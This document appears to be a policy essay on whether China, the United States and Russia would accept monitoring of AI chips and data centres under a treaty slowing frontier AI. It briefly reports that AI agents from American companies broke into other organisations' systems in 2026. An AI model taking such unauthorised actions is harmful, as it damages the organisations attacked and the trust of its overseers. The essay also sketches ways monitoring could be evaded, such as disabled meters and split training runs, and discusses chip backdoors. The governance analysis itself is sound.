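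However, Dong wants to verify the behaviour of AI models. Before a model's release, outside testers would check whether it can write attack code or deceive people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong doesn't propose tracking chips or inspecting data centres, and mentions on-site inspections only as a Cold War precedent. Dong's checks would miss undeclared models, so a treaty that limited training would need further verification.

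Still, Dong's proposal might lead towards facility monitoring. A rival would trust the records only if it trusted the machines that produced them, which would be hard without some access to the hardware or to devices attached to it. Dong doesn't propose such access, and verification before trust may be unusual in China anyway. An essay published on China-US Focus says that Chinese diplomatic culture more commonly treats trust as a condition for cooperation than as a result of it, but that AI is starting to change this.

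Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance are more guarded. Their paper *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomes official dialogue and safety "guardrails" but regards the conditions for comprehensive cooperation as limited for now. The researchers don't discuss monitoring that the two countries would run together, but they do discuss American testing of chips. American export rules from January 2026 require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and the researchers say this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. They add that accepting unilateral testing could look to Beijing like recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

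The newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected other views from around the time of the May summit, and stressed that they aren't government policy. In the most useful of these, Cai Cuihong, the Fudan centre's deputy director, makes reciprocity a condition of cooperation and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. Cai also warns against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI and cloud services as security matters. That principle could complicate a treaty that covers commercial data centres.

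| Expert or institution | What they support | Monitoring of chips or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Dong, Tsinghua | Outside tests of models; tamper-evident records of what models do | Not proposed |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Exchanges on safety testing; crisis exercises; communication about AI incidents | Not mentioned in the newsletter's summary |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Shared "red lines" and more detailed controls on AI in nuclear command | Not mentioned in the newsletter's summary |
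| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | Two-way exchanges on incidents and testing methods | Not mentioned, but rejects frameworks that Washington defines alone |
| Fudan University | Official dialogue and guardrails | Objects to one-sided American testing of chips |
| Jiang, Fudan | Human control of nuclear weapons; no attacks on AI in nuclear command; hotlines | Not proposed |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | American and Chinese leadership on global governance | Not mentioned in the newsletter's summary |

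None of them endorses monitoring chips or sites. Jiang concedes that the measures on nuclear weapons still "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances.

These writings show that experts at leading Chinese institutions can publicly support testing, incident reporting and, in Dong's case, independent verification. They do not amount to seven refusals, because the experts were mostly writing about a dialogue that was about to restart, and Washington hadn't publicly offered to open its own data centres. An academic in Beijing or Shanghai also has little to gain from being the first to invite foreign inspectors. Zhao reports that recent purges have made Chinese generals less willing to support politically risky ideas such as arms control talks, and scholars may well feel some of the same pressure.

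### The H20 episode

The best direct evidence about chip-level monitoring comes from the summer of 2025. The US government had just let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip less powerful than its best models. American lawmakers were promoting the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) describes the bill as still under consideration in November 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, also recommended exploring location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern".

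China reacted quickly. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips for sensitive posts. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips had no backdoors.

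A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, but Nvidia had good reason to take it seriously. In 2023 the same regulator opened a security review of the American memory chip company Micron. Micron failed the review within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying its products.

Two weeks after the summons, a Xinhua commentary objected on political grounds. In *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) accused Washington of turning commercial hardware into a tool for "surveillance and control". Zeng cited reports that American authorities had hidden trackers in server shipments, and quoted Nvidia's chief security officer, who had called kill switches and mandatory tracking "an open invitation for disaster". Beijing was still objecting in July 2026, when senators moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. It denounced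 the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

All this is good evidence that Beijing resists monitoring imposed by a rival, but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to a reciprocal scheme, because the American plan offered China nothing in return. Only the United States would have received the location data, which it would have used to enforce controls meant to deny China chips. China would have learned nothing about American data centres. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts monitoring to keep the benefits of a deal. The American plan included no deal, so China had reason to refuse even if the tracker revealed only the chip's location.

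Beijing's objection to one-sided American tracking should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it would accept reciprocal monitoring, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a fair two-way scheme. Suppose also that Beijing would object to one-sided tracking 90% of the time if it were willing to accept such a scheme, and 98% of the time if it were not. After seeing the objection, the analyst should lower the 30% to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.686), or about 28%.

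By contrast, the treaty drafted at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would track and limit American chips as well as Chinese ones. Beijing might well reject this too, perhaps because it would freeze an American lead, but we can't tell from the H20 episode.

The summons may have had motives besides security. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after American cabinet members called it a fourth-generation chip and said that selling it could help curb the growth of Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative. Regulators who wanted companies to buy from Huawei had a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia even if they didn't believe its chips were dangerous.

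Part of the objection would probably also apply to a two-way scheme, because even under a fair treaty, Chinese engineers couldn't be sure what else an American-designed tracking feature did. A negotiator seeking Chinese consent would be wise to use jointly examined devices instead and to leave out remote shutdown.

### What if the chips are Chinese?

Location checks on Nvidia chips will matter less if China stops depending on those chips. The Fudan researchers say Chinese AI chips made up more than 41% of shipments within China in 2025. They think China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it regards as insecure. McGuire estimates that Chinese production in 2026 will amount to only about 2% of the AI computing power of US firms. But a large share of the AI chips a monitor would find in a new Chinese data centre are already domestic.

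This would remove much of the fear behind the H20 episode. A Chinese company could design the reporting feature, and Chinese security officials could verify for themselves what it sends abroad. Washington would then have to worry that a Huawei chip might under-report its work or give a false location. American engineers would have as much trouble ruling out hidden functions in it as Chinese engineers have with Nvidia's chips.

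Counting chips would become more intrusive, because a count at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would miss chips made in China. Monitors would need either access to Chinese factories, such as those of SMIC, the country's main advanced chipmaker, or to rely on Beijing's figures.

China has a reason to refuse monitoring while export controls remain in force. An accurate count of China's domestic chips would show the United States how well the controls were working. Inspectors inside a factory might also see which foreign machines it can't do without, and Congress is already considering tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. With relations this tense, what inspectors learned could lead directly to new sanctions. The two governments could reduce the problem by using inspectors from other countries who report only totals, or by monitoring data centres but not factories. The second option would be easier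 to accept but would make hidden stocks of chips much harder to rule out.

Monitoring chips designed and made in China would require the Chinese government's agreement. The United States can make tracking a condition of buying an American chip, but it can't impose that condition on Chinese chips.

### Could Chinese regulators make it work?

Even if China's leadership agreed, officials would have to carry out the agreement in a political system very different from the one many treaty proposals are designed for. For example, the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the most powerful AI for 20 years under an international treaty enforced by national regulators. These regulators would be independent of politicians and could shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

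China doesn't have independent regulators and is unlikely to create them. The bodies that oversee AI, including the Cyberspace Administration, answer to the party and the state, and tend to enforce rules in bursts when the leadership demands it. Such a regulator could probably shut down a private laboratory overnight if the leadership wanted it to, but would have much more trouble stopping a project the leadership wanted to protect.

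Local governments are another weak point, because their officials win promotion by delivering growth and investment. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air quality monitors. The situation improved only when Beijing bypassed these officials by sending its own inspection teams. A province could plausibly do something similar with a power meter at the data centre of an AI company it favours.

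Companies might also cheat on their own initiative. The retailer Pinduoduo shipped apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and the company's internal oversight didn't prevent this. Under a treaty with a compute limit, a laboratory might split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the limit, then combine the results.

These are serious problems for *A Narrow Path*, but they matter less for proposals that rely on foreign monitoring. If both sides trust a device or an inspector, nobody has to rely on the local regulator's honesty. If a provincial official unplugs the device, the other country finds out. The regulator needs to be competent and have enough authority to get inspectors access, but it doesn't need to be independent. Zhao's 2020 interview suggests that competence is the smaller problem, since China has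 talented scientists who follow international research on verification. Zhao was more worried about rivalry between parts of the bureaucracy, several of which can block an arms control proposal.

Beijing's weak control over provinces and companies could make it more or less willing to accept monitoring. The leadership might refuse for fear that Washington would blame it for a violation it hadn't ordered. But it had to send its own teams to find out what Hebei was emitting. If it also worried about what its AI companies were doing, it might see some value in monitors that local officials couldn't switch off.

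Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conducts inspections in China alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both Chinese bodies sit within party-led ministries, so neither has the independence that *A Narrow Path* requires, yet the arrangement has worked. This suggests that a treaty could require competence, openness to inspectors and strong central supervision instead of independence. The treaty could also offer local officials training and equipment, which would help them do the job and let the international body see what they were doing.

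But the nuclear precedent is much better evidence that China is able to accept monitoring than that it is willing to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows China, as one of five states, to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors aren't checking whether it builds them. China decides which civilian plants to offer for inspection and keeps its weapons programme out of sight. A treaty limiting AI would have to cover the data centres where a violation would be most valuable, including some that Beijing would rather not declare.

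A closer equivalent to the IAEA arrangement would be for China to offer access to a few civilian data centres it chose, in return for similar access to American ones. This wouldn't verify a limit on training, since either country could carry out prohibited training elsewhere. But it would get both governments to consider a reciprocal offer, which neither the H20 episode nor the Geneva talks did.

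## Would the United States accept it?

Most published doubts about an AI deal concern China. McGuire's case against one, for example, is based on what Beijing would refuse. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoning the same way on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. Amodei called the chances of China joining "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), but thought it worth trying.

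If China accepts any monitoring, it will probably be reciprocal. Chinese or international inspectors would then need access to American data centres, and American officials have rarely had to say publicly whether they would allow that. Indirect evidence suggests they currently wouldn't. Some leading AI companies now say they want a verified slowdown, and the US government has started checking those companies itself, but neither the companies nor the government has agreed to admit foreign inspectors.

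### Reasons to refuse

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China* the week before the May 2026 summit. The paper recommends talking to Beijing but signing nothing. It accepts crisis hotlines, voluntary norms and discussions of military AI. It opposes enforceable limits because countries that comply lose out to one that openly quits, as Japan quit the interwar naval treaties, or that cheats in secret, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. It also argues that AI has nothing like a warship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and an honest research programme looks the same as one that is breaking a treaty.

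This argument leaves out compute. Monitors would count chips and estimate the number of operations in a training run, not count parameters. Operations are a worse measure than tonnage, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, but inspectors could still check them. The biological weapons example arguably supports monitoring, because that treaty has no formal verification system. R Street's other worry, that other countries could catch up while the United States limits its own companies, is harder to answer. This could happen even if every country obeyed the treaty.

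R Street is recommending a policy, not predicting what the government will do. So far, though, US policy has been close to what it recommends. There are official talks and a planned channel for reporting incidents, but the government has announced no limits on AI development.

The administration's stated aims also point towards refusal, because a government that expects a decisive victory in AI has much less reason to accept anything that might delay it. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that President Biden's officials saw AI as a race the country could lead but not necessarily win. On that view, it made sense to protect the country's advantage while working with its rival on shared dangers. President Trump's officials think that the United States can and should win, and they subtitled their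 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

Werbach still considers the safety of the most advanced models a promising area for cooperation, because neither country wants AI systems that act in ways their creators didn't intend. But many dangerous uses of AI are also useful to armies and spies, such as finding unknown software flaws, recruiting agents through persuasion, and disrupting an enemy's AI. Werbach thinks neither government is likely to give these up. A cap on the size of training runs wouldn't require them to give up these uses, but it could bring inspectors into buildings where such work is done.

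The essay dates from November 2025, before AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration has since been "mugged by reality" and now runs a secret system that amounts to licensing for advanced models. The administration's dislike of regulation has therefore proved flexible, but there is no comparable sign that it has become more relaxed about Chinese access.

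Protecting company secrets has, if anything, become a bigger issue. The White House accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the outputs of better ones, and issued a security warning about this in September. Letting Chinese engineers into the buildings that hold those American models would be politically awkward. Semafor noted in May that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its model Mythos, and using a model normally reveals far less than inspecting the site that runs it. But Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic may have been more worried about misuse than about its secrets.

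A reciprocal scheme would also affect the two countries unequally. If McGuire is right about how little computing power Chinese chipmakers can add, the United States has far more computing power to open to inspection. American companies could therefore host most of the inspections, even under identical rules.

### What the AI companies have asked for

The clearest sign of movement toward acceptance is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

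The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them were anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, the figure the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

The signatories are a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which they made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Their seniority makes the statement more impressive. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, who was the lead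 author of the "Winning the Race" plan and now works at OpenAI, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, while Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, conspicuously missing.

None of this is consent to foreign inspection. The statement doesn't mention inspectors, chips or data centres, and someone can want a monitoring device to exist without wanting a rival to attach it to their own network. The wording is deliberately vague, and Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, says it lets people sign without agreeing on how large the risks are or whether it is time to act. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many signatories wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks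 that hold all of them to the same rules. American officials could run such checks on American companies without China's help.

Of the companies, Anthropic has come closest to accepting foreign monitoring. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, it says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if reliable verification systems existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check the others. This implies that other laboratories, probably including Chinese ones, would need some way to check Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't say who would do the checking or what they could see, and it states only what it expects to do, which is weaker than a promise.

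OpenAI has been less specific. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The essay proposes mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. If auditors or government agencies enforced them, OpenAI could meet the standards without any foreigner entering an American data centre. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

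Some restraint has come without an international deal. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026, in Chinese). Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants regulation to impose a longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days.

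Another country would find it hard to verify a waiting period like this. A monitor would have to either find out which model the chips were running and what researchers were using it for, which requires the most intrusive level of monitoring, or trust records from the company or its government. American companies may therefore be most willing to adopt rules that would require the deepest foreign access to verify.

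Sceptics think the companies are mostly trying to improve their image. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* criticises their calls for a slowdown for including no concrete suggestions for enforcing one. A six-week delay is presumably a sacrifice for Anthropic, but supporting a pause that depends on China is a much smaller one if you think China will almost certainly refuse. Chinese diplomats who suggest a pause face the same suspicion, and the way to test either side is to make it a specific offer.

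The Center for American Progress made five proposals for the official dialogue planned for September: an emergency channel for AI safety, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. None would let inspectors into either country. The think tank didn't expect a treaty from one meeting, so it may have left inspections out as premature. But if even a strong supporter of pacing doesn't ask Washington to open its data centres, American officials are under little pressure to consider it.

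The think tank also finds hope in Bessent's remark that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. It says Chinese cooperation might change the US position, though it admits that the position might stay the same. But Bessent was talking about a pause, and a government could want one and still object to the inspections needed to verify it.

### Oversight at home

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that the United States should first prove that any rules work on its own companies, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress and others read the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions. Domestic oversight of American companies could therefore matter to Beijing even though it gives Chinese inspectors no access.

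Some of that oversight is now starting under an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

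A stronger proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. As of 4 December it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Amodei's principles for AI legislation, listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also include evaluators with the same sort of access as employees.

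| Measure | Who does the checking | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditors hired by the six companies | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| June 2026 executive order | US agencies, which test models before release | In effect; voluntary for companies |
| Illinois law SB0315 | Independent auditors of advanced models | Takes effect in January 2027; audits required from January 2028 |
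| SAFE AI Act | US government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| Chip Security Act | Mechanisms the US Commerce Department requires on exported chips | Candidate for the annual defence bill; not yet law |

All five serve American authorities or the American public. An auditor whom OpenAI hires works under a contract and American law, so OpenAI can sue if the auditor leaks its secrets. OpenAI would have no such protection against an inspector who reported to Beijing, so a company that welcomes auditors could reasonably refuse that inspector.

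Domestic oversight might still make foreign monitoring easier. Auditors and evaluators will produce records, and companies will get used to having outsiders on site. A treaty could let another country check a summary of those records instead of inspecting the data centre itself. That country would then have to trust the American auditors, or at least be able to catch them lying.

Oversight can also make the United States less willing to accept foreign monitoring if the government comes to treat AI models as military assets. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies can give the government up to 30 days of access to an advanced model before releasing it. The Asia Society explains that security agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Officials worry that publishing the test's threshold could reveal information about American cyber operations.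 Officials who keep that threshold secret would probably also object to Chinese inspectors near the computers that produced the models.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to compute monitoring, but its aim is to stop chips being smuggled to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". Under that wording, a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas wouldn't need to report its location.

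The Commerce Department could choose among methods including on-site audits, statements from companies, and signals that show where a chip is. It would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement. The industry's trade association calls the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The United States may therefore soon require location checks, and perhaps inspections, at foreign data centres, though it has never offered to accept them at its own.

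In mid-November the Act was one of three chip security bills that might go into the annual defence bill. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the chip export controls in the defence bill.

Amodei supports all three bills. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, which may explain his support. His position is coherent, but it means a leading American advocate of a verified pause also backs the kind of one-sided tracking that Beijing denounced in 2025.

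### Who could block it

The president would have to make or accept the offer, and could block monitoring by never raising it. A president can agree to some forms of monitoring without a treaty, but a successor could drop them just as easily. China might hesitate to reveal where its chips are in return for access that could end after the next American election.

Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a formal treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Semafor asked three senators about the planned AI talks in May 2026, and their answers didn't follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property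 theft.

All three senators were discussing talks rather than inspections. Blumenthal's objection would apply much more strongly to Chinese engineers inspecting a data centre than to Chinese diplomats negotiating. Even Kim's openness has limits. When Xi Jinping visited in September, Kim joined the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference to pressure Trump over China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Three senators are a small sample, but it isn't obvious where 67 votes for Chinese inspections would come from.

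Congress could also approve monitoring with exceptions that weaken it. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Senators would probably want the same exception for AI, and China would then expect an equivalent right. Each country could keep inspectors out of the sites where the other most feared cheating.

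The intelligence agencies would have a strong say in which sites those were. The Asia Society expects the National Security Agency (NSA), which hacks foreign networks and protects American ones, to insist on a major role in judging advanced models. It says the NSA carries more weight than the other agencies involved. Even without a formal veto, the NSA could tell the president that a monitoring device might leak secrets, and few people outside the agency could prove it wrong.

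Monitoring could also stall without anyone opposing it. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who make decisions aren't the ones who understand advanced models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing models but has no power over their release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, yet the Treasury, which has little background in AI and few staff for the task, leads the talks with China. The State Department has an arms control bureau, but the Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach suits a technology with so much money at stake.

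These obstacles concern the testing of AI models. Monitoring data centres would add other tasks, such as tracking chips and escorting inspectors. No agency is clearly responsible for preparing an American offer. The Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a patchwork of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

Companies own the data centres and have a lot to lose. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a treaty that limited AI's growth could hurt investors well outside the industry. The companies could lobby against monitoring or challenge it in court. Even willing companies might need legal protection before they coordinated a slowdown, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", named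 this as one of the difficulties. The companies that have endorsed a verified slowdown also don't control all the relevant data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from firms such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would also have to consider their other customers' secrets.

A determined president could probably overcome the companies' resistance. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. But according to the Asia Society, the order to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using a model because foreign adversaries and others might get around its safeguards. Monitoring would instead require the government to make companies give foreigners access.

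## Would Russia accept it, and would its consent be needed?

Nobody seems to have published an assessment, at least in English, of whether Russia would accept monitoring of its AI chips or data centres. Analysts have written a lot about Russian AI, but mostly about why it is so far behind. *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian institute best known for its work on nuclear weapons, covers the related subject of cyber threats but not AI chips.

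The remaining evidence is indirect, such as an official paper on military AI and Russia's behaviour in UN talks about autonomous weapons. Most of it suggests Russia would refuse, but none of it is about data centres. The evidence on whether Russia's consent is needed is better. The United States and China could probably start monitoring without it, because Russia has so few of the relevant chips, but they would find it harder to leave Russia out of a strict or long-lasting limit.

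### What Russia has said

In a June position paper for UN consultations on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) didn't object to an international dialogue. But it wanted to avoid "arbitrary international oversight" and discriminatory export controls, and it insisted that states exchange information about their military AI only voluntarily. It also wanted each government to decide for itself how to make private companies comply with international law in this field.

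Compulsory inspections fit badly with this. Still, the paper covers only military AI, and the word "arbitrary" leaves room for oversight that Russia helped to design. Russia also said it was willing to discuss transparency and confidence-building measures.

Two other passages may be worse for compute monitoring. Russia argues that AI technology is neutral, so talks should focus on how armies use it and not on the technology itself. A cap on training runs would limit the technology whatever its purpose. Russia also calls summits with limited membership "destructive", because a few countries work out standards there and then impose them on everyone else as "ready-made solutions". It was referring to a series of summits on responsible military AI, but the description would also fit a treaty that Washington and Beijing wrote together and then presented to Moscow.

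Russian domestic policy also suggests that Russia would resist monitoring. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that Russia's first federal AI law, due to take effect on 1 September 2026, makes technological independence a national goal. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, President Putin sees AI that Russians build and manage as the only way to avoid Western domination and meddling. His government seems unlikely to welcome an American device on its network cables, especially now that American and Russian nuclear inspections have ended.

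Russian companies already rely on Chinese AI, but this is weak evidence that Russia would find Chinese monitors easier to accept. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes how T-Bank built its language models on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and says that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. However, a bank can run a downloaded model without showing its maker anything, whereas monitoring would require Russia to let inspectors see how its computing power is used.

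### The autonomous weapons talks

The most recent test of Russia's stance on AI rules came in Geneva in November 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

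A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any "negotiations". At about two in the morning, the majority offered a text that now left open whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*.

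The episode does little to set Russia apart from the United States. Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" suggests that it isn't ready to admit inspectors, but the United States also opposed talks on binding rules, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported beforehand. Løvold blames both countries for the result.

Weapons rules and data-centre checks are also separate questions, so Russia could consistently reject one and accept the other. The Geneva proposal was about what autonomous weapons may do, and Russia wants to use them in the war it is fighting. A drone can pick its target with a small onboard chip, so a limit on large training runs wouldn't stop it. A country could also sign a ban on autonomous weapons without letting foreigners into its data centres.

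Russia's position on procedure probably does carry over from the episode. Russia defended a format in which it has a veto, and it also demands consensus in its June paper. It would presumably want the same in any body that monitored computing power.

### How much computing power does Russia have?

As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, gives the European Union less than 5% and all remaining countries together about 5%. The chart doesn't list Russia separately, but Russia shares that 5% with Japan, Britain, India, South Korea and the Gulf states, among others, so its own share is probably far smaller.

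These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered only 10–20% of global capacity in March 2025, and the data record where a cluster is, not who uses it. A secret Russian cluster could be missing, and chips that Russians rent abroad would count towards another country's total.

Other evidence also suggests that Russia is short of chips. A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that Russia's annual imports of AI chips and similar processors had fallen 84% from their level before the war in Ukraine. Buyers can still get some through China or Central Asia, but they struggle to get large numbers. The true fall may be smaller, because smugglers falsify customs forms. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030. Most AI chips are made with TSMC's five-nanometre processes, which are several generations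 ahead.

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's lag in AI on sanctions and the emigration of specialists, but above all on weak property rights and courts that can't protect a successful company from the elite. Kiselev calls GigaChat, one of the main Russian models, a niche product for the domestic market and particularly the state. The Indian think tank Gateway House is more impressed, noting that Russia's AI sector survived sanctions and built its own models. Both could be right, because a country can build a useful chatbot with far less computing power than the leaders have.

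Even a small share can be a lot of chips. If Russia had 0.1% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch counts worldwide, a percentage invented for illustration, it would have about 20,000. If they were all comparable to H100s, half of them could do a leading 2024 training run in about a month. Russia could therefore still matter to a treaty that bans much smaller runs, even though it is irrelevant to a race for the best model.

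### What a treaty would do to a country that stayed out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted at MIRI, gives the clearest reasons for starting with the United States and China. It estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both therefore have to join at the start, but their agreement won't hold for long unless other countries join too. Starting with two countries also makes the rules easier to change, because only the members of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, have to agree.

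Members would no longer recognize the right of non-members to own large groups of AI chips. They would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make those chips, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. To keep AI chips from reaching non-members illicitly, members would have to announce every transfer at least 14 days ahead, get it approved, and let inspectors watch. The drafters intended these restrictions partly as an incentive to join, since members could normally buy chips.

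Most of the pressure in the draft would work less well on Russia than on an ordinary outsider.

| What the draft provides for | How it might work on Russia |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines | Potentially very well, if China takes part |
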